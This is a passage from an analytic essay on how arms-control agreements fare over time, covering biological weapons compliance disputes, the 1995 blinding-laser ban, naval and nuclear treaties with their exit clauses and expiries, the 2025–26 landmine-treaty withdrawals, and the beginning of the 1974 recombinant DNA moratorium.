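The American government says that two parties to the Convention, Russia and North Korea, now have offensive programmes. Its yearly compliance reports have assessed since 2021 that Russia has one. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) has biological weapons entries for Russia, North Korea, China and Iran. RFA's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) quotes the State Department's judgment that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme. The State Department report also criticizes China for not disclosing details of its past weapons work, according to The Washington Times (2025).

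These are intelligence assessments, and the public versions give little evidence for their conclusions. The mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war are a reason for caution. But many scientists also doubted the American suspicions about Sverdlovsk, which turned out to be correct.

A newer accusation is that Russia poisoned Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024. Russia denies this. Giordano (2026), in *Breaking (Bad) Biotech*, notes that European governments reported at the Munich Security Conference that someone had used a toxin derived from poison frogs. Toxins fall under both the biological and the chemical weapons conventions, but Russia's accusers have reason to prefer the chemical one because the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has its own inspectors, while the BWC has no such body. FDD (2026), a policy brief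 from a hawkish Washington think tank, urges them to seek an investigation through that organisation.

Russia itself accuses laboratories in Ukraine of doing military biological work with American money. In 2022 it became the first state to take a complaint to the Security Council under Article VI. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

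Russia renewed the charge in June 2026, after Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, announced an inquiry into American funding of laboratories abroad and released documents on the subject. In Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026), the Russian general Alexei Rtishchev cites a map of Ukrainian laboratories that studied the germs that cause plague, anthrax and Ebola. In October a Russian diplomat told a United Nations committee that Russia was still waiting for American answers, according to RT's *МИД* (2026).

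The map proves much less than Rtishchev suggests. Public health laboratories study dangerous germs to detect and treat disease, which is legal under the general-purpose criterion. Russia would have to show a hostile purpose, and a list of germs is not evidence of one. The same standard applies to accusations against Russia. Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia's anti-plague laboratory* (2026) reports that officials gave conflicting accounts after an employee of a Russian plague research institute died in the autumn of 2026. The death is not evidence of weapons work, but 47 years after Sverdlovsk, the BWC still gives inspectors no right to visit the site and check.

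### The working group and the 2027 review

At the ninth review conference, in 2022, the parties agreed to try again. They set up a working group to develop measures to strengthen the Convention, "including possible legally binding measures" (mandate quoted in Littlewood and Lentzos, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2024). The conference also decided in principle on two new mechanisms, one to help states cooperate on peaceful biology and the other to review new science and advise the parties on it (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025).

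By the end of its ninth session, in August 2026, the group had agreed or nearly agreed on 93.5% of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), by the long-time observer Richard Guthrie. Transfer controls remained deeply contested, as NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) notes. Some states wanted easier access to biological materials and technology, while others wanted to keep their right to refuse exports. Negotiators had split over much the same issue in 2001.

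Agreement would not bring inspections soon. The compliance section that delegates were settling in August was about what future talks on verification might cover. After 60 days of formal meetings over four years, agreement would give the parties two advisory mechanisms and an agenda for further talks. That is more than they achieved in the previous two decades, but the protocol rejected in 2001 would have gone much further.

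The group's tenth and last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish a report for the 2027 review conference. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged delegates to reach consensus that week and warned that AI and biotechnology were making it easier to obtain biology's destructive power. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had told them in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". According to CBW Events, some delegates were already quietly suggesting that a different forum might work better. Guthrie himself thinks the Geneva Protocol would be the obvious choice.

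The Convention itself would survive such a failure because it has no end date. Opponents cannot end the ban by refusing to renew it, but the parties have also never had to choose between repairing the treaty and losing it, so they are under less pressure to fix it. Any one of them can block a repair under the consensus rule. Their only deadline is the end of the working group's mandate.

### Failure or success?

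The main evidence that the ban failed is that the Soviet Union violated it. Of all the parties, the Soviet Union had the greatest means and motive to build biological weapons, and after signing the BWC it built more of them than anyone before or since, partly under cover of the peaceful research that the treaty permits. South Africa, a party since 1975, also ran a small secret programme in the 1980s and early 1990s. American compliance is weaker evidence of success than it looks, because the United States had already decided before the treaty existed that the weapons were of little use.

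Those who call the ban a success point to what governments say and do in public. No state now claims a right to biological weapons or defends having them. North Korea denies having any, and Russia presents itself as the Convention's defender when it accuses Ukraine. Even the Soviet Union hid its programme, at great expense, and Yeltsin treated it as something to confess and stop. By contrast, states with nuclear weapons parade them and build doctrines around them. Most countries with an advanced biotechnology industry could probably make biological weapons, yet the United States accuses only two of having an active programme.

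The fact that no country has withdrawn adds little to this second case. A country that withdraws must give three months' notice and publicly explain its decision to the Security Council. Because the treaty has no inspectors, a country can avoid both by staying in and cheating, as the Soviet Union did.

The ban has succeeded, but less broadly than its supporters suggest. It has worked for the many states that saw little value in these weapons, giving them a reason not to reconsider and some confidence that their neighbours would not either. It did not stop the Soviet Union, which wanted the weapons badly and could work in secret. Permanence helped once the cheating came out. If the Convention had lasted only twenty years, it would have come up for renewal in 1995, three years after Yeltsin admitted to the Soviet programme and the same year Iraq admitted to its own. Its parties would have had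 to decide whether to sign again with states that had just deceived them.

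## Blinding lasers: a permanent ban agreed before wide use

In October 1995, states meeting in Vienna adopted a ban on laser weapons designed to blind people. The ban is Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that regulates landmines, incendiary weapons and other arms through separate protocols. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, Protocol IV has no end date and no inspectors. It is much narrower, though, because it bans only the use and transfer of the weapons, and states may still develop, make and store them.

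A party can leave Protocol IV on a year's notice, but if it is at war when the notice expires, it stays bound until the war ends. If a state outside the protocol joins the fighting, the ban still applies between the parties, whereas the Hague declarations lapsed in that situation.

### The weapons in development

Armies already measured distances and guided bombs with lasers, which could accidentally injure eyes. The eye focuses a laser beam onto a tiny spot on the retina, making the beam about 100,000 times more intense. Binoculars and gun sights gather more light and make the injury worse. According to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), doctors studying these injuries found no effective treatment. Goggles could block one known wavelength, but a weapon could fire several.

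The American weapon closest to production was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which soldiers would mount on an M-16 rifle. The army described it as a way to find and disable enemy sights and sensors, but it could burn a retina from 3,000 feet away. The army planned to buy about 2,500. Two related weapons, Stingray and Dazer, went to the Gulf War in 1991, but nobody used them. By some estimates the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons without fully fielding one.

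The Chinese company Norinco was more open about its laser's purpose. In the spring of 1995 it showed the ZM-87 at an arms fair in the Philippines, with a leaflet that advertised its power to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The ZM-87 stood on a tripod and weighed about 33 kilograms. According to Norinco's specifications, it could injure the naked eye at up to two to three kilometres and cause temporary blindness at up to ten.

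Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, calls blinding lasers the first weapon since 1868 that states banned before anyone used it in battle. She took part in the talks as a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Her claim may be slightly too strong. American military intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s, and Britain had put a dazzling laser on some warships early in that decade. But no army had fielded blinding lasers in large numbers.

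### How the ban reached the agenda

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against people was illegal. A few states that wanted laser weapons objected, and most others thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC then held four meetings between 1989 and 1991 with laser specialists, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers. One meeting compared blindness with other war wounds, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. Human Rights Watch later replied that soldiers would probably shoot the people they had blinded.

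Public anger about landmines created the opportunity for the ban. It led France to request a conference to review the CCW, and Sweden pressed until the plans left room for a new protocol. The ICRC published a brochure with a cover picture of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and won support from medical and veterans' associations. Many governments had never thought about blinding lasers, so much of the campaign consisted of persuading them that the weapons were real, which Norinco's leaflet helped to do.

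By January 1995, twenty-five countries backed a protocol at the preparatory talks. The United States was the only delegation to oppose having one at all, and the conference was likely to require consensus.

### Why the United States changed its position

American military lawyers had concluded that blinding enemy soldiers was legal. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) quotes the American delegate Michael Matheson telling the January meeting that the difficulties for legitimate lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits".

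That same month, American marines covering the withdrawal of UN troops from Somalia carried experimental lasers. Their commander, Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, forbade them to dazzle anyone with the lasers, and the Pentagon began to review its policy. In May, Human Rights Watch (1995) published details of ten American laser weapon programmes, which added to the pressure. The ZM-87 showed that other countries would soon have such weapons. Experts at the ICRC's meetings had warned that rich countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry to urge a ban.

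Perry found that few senior officers thought blinding useful or appropriate. Jan Lodal, a Pentagon policy official, said that it made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. On 1 September Perry prohibited lasers designed to permanently blind people and announced support for a treaty.

The army had signed a contract for the first fifty LCMS weapons the day before. Human Rights Watch suspected that Perry had worded the policy to protect them, since the army classed the LCMS as an anti-sensor weapon. But in October, during the Vienna talks, the Pentagon cancelled the programme. The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* reports that the army had already spent $23 million on it. A Pentagon spokesman said that the weapon had little real value and that its backpack was so heavy that a soldier could carry nothing else. An army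 manager quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare* instead blamed the public stigma around laser weapons.

Both explanations are probably right. The LCMS weighed as much in August, when the army ordered it, as it did in October, so its defects alone cannot explain the timing. The campaign made senior civilians examine a programme that had received little scrutiny, and they found few officers willing to defend it.

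### What the protocol covers

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) largely follows Perry's wording. It bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to "unenhanced vision". The delegates disagreed about the word "specifically". France took it to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second purpose. Britain preferred "primarily", while the Americans said the word covered weapons for which blinding was one of several functions. The ICRC persuaded the delegates to write the American meaning into the text, so the ban applies to weapons designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

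"Unenhanced vision" means the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses, but not an eye behind binoculars or a gun sight. A weapon designed to blind only people looking through such devices therefore seems to fall outside Article 1. This is a large gap, because snipers, gunners and artillery observers are among the most likely targets.

Article 3 exempts blindness that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate laser use, including use against optical equipment. Campaigners called this a loophole. Doswald-Beck argues that it does not excuse aiming a laser at someone using binoculars. The beam blinds the user without damaging the binoculars, so the injury is deliberate. That is the better reading of Article 3, but it does not extend Article 1 to enhanced vision. A lawyer condemning such an attack might have to rely on the older, more disputed rule against unnecessary suffering,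 which also lay behind the Hague ban on expanding bullets.

Under Article 2, states must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid permanently blinding people with any laser system, including by training their troops. An earlier draft would have banned blinding as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a range-finder would face war crimes charges, so the final text places the duty on states.

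Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of vision, equivalent to eyesight worse than 20/200 with both eyes. Someone with 20/200 vision must stand 20 feet away to see what most people can see from 200. An eye specialist told the delegates that this scale measures blur and suits cataracts better than laser burns, which destroy patches of the retina. Several governments still wanted a number so they could tell whether someone had broken the ban. Read literally, the definition excludes a soldier who loses one eye. It also requires the loss to be irreversible, and a critic of such bans points out in Just Security that treatments for blindness are improving quickly, which could undermine the rule.

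Ten states wanted to ban production as well. Four states objected that this would require verification, which the conference had no time to negotiate. India backed an Austrian proposal that parties should at least consult each other about compliance problems, but the delegates ran out of time for that too. The ban on transfers stayed in the text because Austria and others insisted on it. It covers sales to any state or armed group, so it directly affected export products like the ZM-87.

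### Lasers that stayed legal

Range-finders, target designators, lasers that attack sensors, and dazzlers all remained legal. Dazzlers blind people temporarily, and American forces later used them in Iraq. But a laser that dazzles at one distance can blind permanently at a shorter one. Human Rights Watch (1998) warned that the United States seemed to be turning some of its old blinding weapons into dazzlers, though it also reported that the Pentagon had cancelled several programmes.

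In the 2020s Britain, Israel and the United States have built lasers to burn through drones and other targets. Their purpose is to destroy equipment, so the protocol does not ban them. It also does not ban lasers meant to kill people. Light reflected from a drone could injure the eyes of people nearby, so the duty to take precautions matters more now than it did in 1995, when most military lasers were far weaker.

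### Compliance and alleged injuries

Protocol IV took effect on 30 July 1998. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* listed 111 parties to it in March 2025, including China, which joined in 1998, and the United States, which joined in 2009. Iran and North Korea are not parties to the Convention itself.

*Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) found that no party had ever violated the protocol and that no state had used permanently blinding lasers in war. There have been accusations about lasers, however. In April 1997, before the protocol was in force, a Canadian helicopter crew photographed the *Kapitan Man*, a Russian cargo ship, near the coast of Washington State. The pilot and Jack Daly, an American naval officer on the helicopter, later reported eye injuries. The Pentagon said that Daly's injury was consistent with a laser,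 but a search of the ship found no laser, and in 2002 a jury rejected Daly's claim against the shipping company.

In 2003 the American military said that lasers had illuminated two of its helicopters near the border between North and South Korea. Nobody was hurt, but press reports suggested that the North Koreans had used a Chinese-made ZM-87. North Korea was not bound by the protocol, and a sale by China would have broken the transfer ban only if it happened after China joined.

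In 2018 the United States accused China of pointing a laser at American aircraft near China's base in Djibouti and causing minor eye injuries to two airmen. China denied the accusation. In 2023 the Philippines said a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded some of its sailors with a green laser. China replied that its crew had only been measuring distance and speed. In 2025 Britain accused a Russian ship of aiming lasers at British pilots.

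None of these later accusations involves permanent blindness, and all concern peacetime encounters. Austria had proposed that the protocol apply in peace as well as war, but the delegates limited it to armed conflict, so these incidents would probably not breach the ban on use even if proven. They show that states are willing to point lasers at each other's crews when they expect the effects to wear off.

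It is also hard to tell from an injury what kind of laser caused it. In the Gulf War an American soldier saw a red flash from an Iraqi bunker and lost the sight of one eye. Doctors found signs of a laser burn, but a range-finder could have caused it as easily as a blinding weapon. Scharre and Lamberth argue that a ban can work without formal verification if states can observe each other's behaviour. States could probably detect mass blinding because it would leave many victims. A few cases would be much harder to attribute, and a hidden stockpile would be legal anyway.

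### What the case proves

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control, often cite Protocol IV. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015), written with a Harvard law clinic, argues that states can ban a weapon before anyone deploys it and still leave related technology unharmed. Since 1995 armies have kept improving their laser guidance systems, and surgeons routinely use lasers to correct eyesight. The ICRC made a similar case in 2026, calling the protocol proof of "how effective preventive regulation can be".

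Crootof, a law professor, thinks the ban succeeded because states lost little by agreeing to it. They knew what blinding lasers did and what they were giving up, and they could still use dazzlers to much the same effect, as well as every other kind of military laser. Crootof lists twelve features that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed, such as a weapon that is ineffective or a ban with a clear and narrow scope. Autonomous weapons clearly have only one of these features, an active public campaign. They are already in use, they can do things that human soldiers can't, and they have no agreed definition.

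Human Rights Watch accepts that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might. It argues that this difference makes a ban on autonomous weapons more urgent. That may be true, but it does not answer Crootof's question of whether states would agree to such a ban and obey it. They might not, because the features that make a weapon dangerous enough to need a ban can also make governments want to keep it.

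The low value of blinding lasers was less obvious beforehand than it seems now. The United States funded them for two decades, and in 1995 the Marine Corps still ranked a laser weapon fourteenth among the 29 types of equipment it most needed for close combat. Without the campaign, the army would probably have received its fifty LCMS weapons and might have found uses for them. Some officers will defend a weapon once their army has trained with it and written it into its plans, and the campaign stopped the LCMS before that happened.

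This reply preserves part of the precedent, which is that campaigners can stop a marginal weapon if they act before an army depends on it. But in 1995 Human Rights Watch itself told governments that the military value of these lasers was "very limited", and Perry's officials came to agree. Campaigners against autonomous weapons cannot argue that those weapons have little military value. In November 2026 a CCW conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty on them because of opposition from the United States and Russia, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

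## Arms treaties that expired, were extended or were abandoned

Most treaties on battleships and nuclear missiles limited these weapons instead of banning them, because governments valued them far more than blinding lasers. The treaties still give the clearest evidence on end dates and exit clauses, because the parties often had strong reasons to leave. The United States left a missile defence treaty and five European states left the landmine ban, although both agreements had unlimited duration. The parties to another treaty, which had a 25-year term, made it permanent. The last limits on American and Russian nuclear forces expired, although neither country had withdrawn from them.

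| Treaty | Term | How a party could leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To 31 December 1936, then no end date | Two years' notice, which ended the treaty for everyone | Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then a decision on how long to extend | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | The parties made it permanent in 1995; North Korea announced its exit in 2003 |
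| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events | The United States left in June 2002 |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | Unlimited | Six months' notice, but no exit during a war | Five states left between December 2025 and February 2026 |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, with one extension of up to five | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | It expired on 5 February 2026 |

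### The Washington Naval Treaty: one notice ended it for all

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop a race to build battleships. The treaty (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922) let the United States and Britain each keep a replacement fleet of up to 525,000 tons. Japan could have 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, none of the five could start a new battleship for ten years. Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the Americans and the British promised not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

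Under Article XXIII, the treaty would run until the end of 1936 and then continue indefinitely, unless a party had given notice at least two years before that date. After 1936, any party could still end it on two years' notice. A party did not have to give a reason, but its notice ended the treaty for all five parties, which then had to meet within a year.

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. Its navy had come to see the lower ratio as a humiliation, and the Americans and British had refused Japan's demand for equal limits. TIME reported that the whole world had long expected the move. The treaty was in force for just over 13 years, not the 24 that Finke gives.

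The battleship limits largely worked while they lasted. The three biggest navies scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships, and none of them started a prohibited battleship before the treaty ended. The cruiser limits worked less well. The treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons but did not cap how many a navy could have, so the navies competed to build them, and several Italian and Japanese cruisers exceeded the size limit. In London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit cruiser numbers too, and to put off building new battleships until the end of 1936.

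The parties also prepared for the treaty to expire. Japanese designers began work in 1934 on the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty allowed, and a shipyard laid its keel in November 1937. Britain began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it legally could.

The two-year notice period gave the other powers time to plan for Japan's departure. In March 1936 Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty that limited the size of ships but not their number. It was to run until the end of 1942, but it let the parties exceed its limits if a country outside the treaty did, and in 1938 they raised the cap on battleships to 45,000 tons because Japan would not disclose its plans. Ending the old treaty for everyone had spared the other four parties from obeying limits that Japan could ignore, but it also let one dissatisfied party cancel limits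 that the others might have wanted to keep among themselves.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: a 25-year term that became permanent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since March 1970, forbids states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. In return, the five nuclear powers it recognises promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, and all parties promised to help each other use nuclear energy peacefully. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to be permanent from the start. Italy, West Germany and others did not want to give up nuclear weapons permanently in exchange for a vague promise.

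The compromise, in Article X, was to hold a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of the parties would decide whether to continue the treaty indefinitely or extend it for one or more fixed periods. Unusually, Article X did not let the conference simply end the treaty, and the majority's decision would bind every party, so no single objector could block an extension.

The conference met in New York in April and May 1995. The nuclear powers and their allies wanted an indefinite extension. Indonesia and several other non-aligned states preferred a series of 25-year terms, because each renewal would give them a chance to demand progress on disarmament. Egypt and other Arab states were reluctant to commit permanently while Israel, which most governments believe has nuclear weapons, stayed outside the treaty.

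Canada collected more than a hundred sponsors for an indefinite extension, enough to win a vote. But a divided vote would have made the treaty permanent over the objections of many members. South Africa, which had recently dismantled its nuclear bombs, suggested a way to win them over, and the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, negotiated a package based on it. On 11 May the parties adopted the package without a vote.

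The package tied the indefinite extension to two other decisions. One strengthened the review conferences, which the parties would keep holding every five years, with preparatory meetings in between. The other set out principles and goals for disarmament, including a treaty banning nuclear tests by the end of 1996, talks on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive" efforts to reduce arsenals. The United States, Russia and Britain sponsored a separate resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

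Much of what was promised when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was extended indefinitely in 1995 remains undelivered. States have not agreed a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons, and the Middle East still has no zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The 2015 review conference broke down over plans for a conference on the zone. The non-aligned states had feared this outcome, because after 1995 they could complain at review conferences but could no longer threaten to withhold an extension.

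Their loss was probably smaller than it looks. Most of them wanted the treaty because it stopped their neighbours from building nuclear weapons, so a threat to let it lapse would have been hard to believe. The United States and Russia also kept cutting their arsenals for well over a decade after the vote. But Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for disarmament, writes in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the major nuclear powers have made no progress on disarmament for more than 15 years. A renewal vote in 2020 would at least have forced those powers to offer something.

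#### North Korea's disputed exit

A party may leave the NPT much as it may leave the Biological Weapons Convention, by citing "extraordinary events" and giving three months' notice (Finke gives six months, but the treaty text has three). North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after international inspectors demanded access to two suspected nuclear waste sites. It suspended the notice in June, one day before its withdrawal would have taken effect.

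On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with immediate effect. It blamed American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It argued that it had served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. Other governments replied that a state could not count notice served a decade earlier, and that North Korea was already violating the treaty when it left. Many governments still do not recognise the withdrawal.

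The NPT does not give anyone the job of settling disputes over whether a state is still a member. At a meeting of the parties in 2003, the chair held North Korea's nameplate to avoid ruling on its membership. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. According to Finke, no other state had used the withdrawal clause by mid-2026.

### Leaving permanent treaties: missile defence and landmines

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. If neither country could block the other's retaliation, neither would dare to strike first, and neither would need more missiles to get through the other's defences. The treaty had unlimited duration. Its withdrawal clause closely resembled the NPT's and required six months' notice.

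The Soviet Union broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in the 1980s by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, and admitted the violation in 1989. The United States had complained but stayed in the treaty. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, when relations with Moscow were much better, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

The American notice, in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, gave two reasons: the Soviet Union no longer existed, and other states and groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, with several states also developing long-range missiles. Bush linked the decision to the terrorist attacks of three months earlier, a weak argument because missile defences could not have stopped the airliners the attackers used. But the treaty's withdrawal clause let each party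 judge what counted as an extraordinary event, so Russia had no legal means of contesting the decision.

Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, accepted that the ABM Treaty allowed the United States to withdraw, but called the decision a mistake and said that Russian missiles could penetrate American defences anyway. The day after the treaty ended, Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never taken effect. Russia stayed in the original START treaty and signed a new treaty on warheads in 2002.

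The more serious consequences of the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty came years after some had judged it harmless in 2002. In 2018 Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons and described them as a response to the withdrawal. He may have wanted these weapons anyway, but American missile defences gave him a reason to build ones that could evade interception.

The 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, had far more members than the ABM Treaty and, until recently, a better record. It has no end date, and no party left before 2025. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, counts 166 parties before the recent withdrawals. Russia, China and the United States never joined.

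Five countries on or near Russia's border left the landmine ban treaty within two months of one another. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, according to MAG, a mine-clearance charity. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025) reports that all five cited the growing military danger from Russia. Poland argued in its notice, in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), that an enemy could "exploit the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint".

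Finland and Poland both joined the treaty only in 2012. They made a permanent commitment when war with Russia seemed unlikely, then withdrew when it became harder to keep. The danger did not make withdrawal inevitable, since Norway also borders Russia and decided to stay.

Under Article 20, a withdrawal takes effect after six months or, if the state is then at war, when the war ends. The rule stops an army from abandoning the ban when it most wants mines. It may also encourage states that fear an attack to leave early, because once they are attacked it is too late to withdraw before the war ends. A softer rule on wartime use might have kept some of the five in the treaty, but it would have weakened the ban for everyone else.

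Ukraine could not leave because it was already at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention's operation instead. The other parties rejected this at their annual meeting in December, saying that the convention does not allow suspension. The naval treaty of 1922, by contrast, expressly let a party suspend most of its duties during a war that affected its naval defence. Ukraine would also struggle to argue that the war was an unforeseen change of circumstances, since the drafters anticipated war in Article 20. The rejection changed little in practice, and Ukraine still claimed the suspension in December 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

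The effects of the five withdrawals are only starting to appear. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines, according to Abramson. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or wounded at least 6,929 people in 2025, more than in any of the previous four years. The withdrawals cannot explain that figure, because the earliest took effect four days before the year ended. About 160 states remain in the convention.

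### New START: limits that ran out

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* puts the warhead limit 74% below the one in the 1991 START treaty. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. At some, inspectors chose a missile and counted the warheads on it, which no satellite can do.

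Article XIV of New START set a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *New START Treaty*). The treaty took effect on 5 February 2011. The United States and Russia extended it by the full five years on 3 February 2021, two days before it would have expired. Any further extension would have required an amendment, which both countries would have had to ratify like a new treaty.

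In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START because of Western military support for Ukraine, but he did not withdraw from the treaty (The Moscow Times, 2026). Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. After the suspension, Russia also stopped sharing data, though it promised to respect the treaty's limits. The US State Department later reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024, but it could not confirm this without inspections.

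In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The American government never formally accepted, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Even if that deal existed, its six months ran out in August without a new agreement.

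Nothing has replaced New START. President Donald Trump wants a new agreement that includes China, but AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has little reason to accept limits. China has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and Putin said that nobody would have to comply with the declaration, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The most hopeful sign was that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, an omission noted in Arms Control Association's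 *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But the three countries have held nuclear talks with Britain and France since 2010 without agreeing any limits.

An end date does not always leave such a gap. The original START treaty expired in December 2009, while the United States and Russia were still negotiating its successor. They said they would keep to its spirit, and New START took effect fourteen months later. As Koremenos's theory would predict, the deadline led them to renegotiate the terms. New START's own deadline in 2026 had no such effect, because the two governments were not negotiating and the United States wanted to include China, which had refused.

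If New START had copied the naval treaty's exit clause, its limits would have continued until one side gave notice. Russia seemed unwilling to be the one to end them, since it had suspended its participation without withdrawing and then offered to keep the limits. The United States is harder to predict. Trump had already withdrawn from a treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, after accusing Russia of cheating, and could have done the same with New START to press for a deal that included China. But he would have had to announce and defend that decision, whereas New START expired in February 2026 without any action from him.

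## Recombinant DNA: a moratorium that ended in safety rules

In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off two types of genetic experiment until researchers had evaluated the hazards or learned to contain them. This condition set the moratorium apart from arms treaties, which ended on a set date or when a party left. The moratorium had no legal force. It lasted seven months and gave way to safety rules, which the American government later relaxed in stages.

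### What biologists feared

In its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, described how biologists make recombinant DNA. They use bacterial enzymes to cut DNA from two organisms so that the ends of one fit the ends of the other. They attach the foreign piece to a carrier, usually a virus or a plasmid (a small loop of bacterial DNA), which takes it into a living cell. As the cell multiplies, it copies the foreign genes along with its own.

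The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut and can swap genes with bacteria that cause disease. Biologists feared that a strain carrying a toxin gene, a new resistance to antibiotics or part of a cancer virus might infect a laboratory worker and spread. Laboratory habits added to the risk. Many of the researchers had trained as biochemists and, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, thought of microbes more as chemicals than as germs. Some transferred cultures by mouth, sucking them into a glass tube plugged with cotton.

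The worry began in 1971, when the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his group were preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, phoned to object, and Berg postponed putting the hybrid into *E. coli*. SV40 had already contaminated polio vaccine given to several million people. When about 100 scientists reviewed the evidence in January 1973, they found no sign that the virus had changed cancer rates, though they wanted a fuller study.

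That year Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, two Californian researchers, showed how easily the new enzymes could splice genes. Scientists who heard about the work at a conference in June voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to chair a committee. According to Time's *Doomsday*, other laboratories were by then requesting plasmids for the kind of tumour virus experiment Berg had given up.

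### The letter of July 1974

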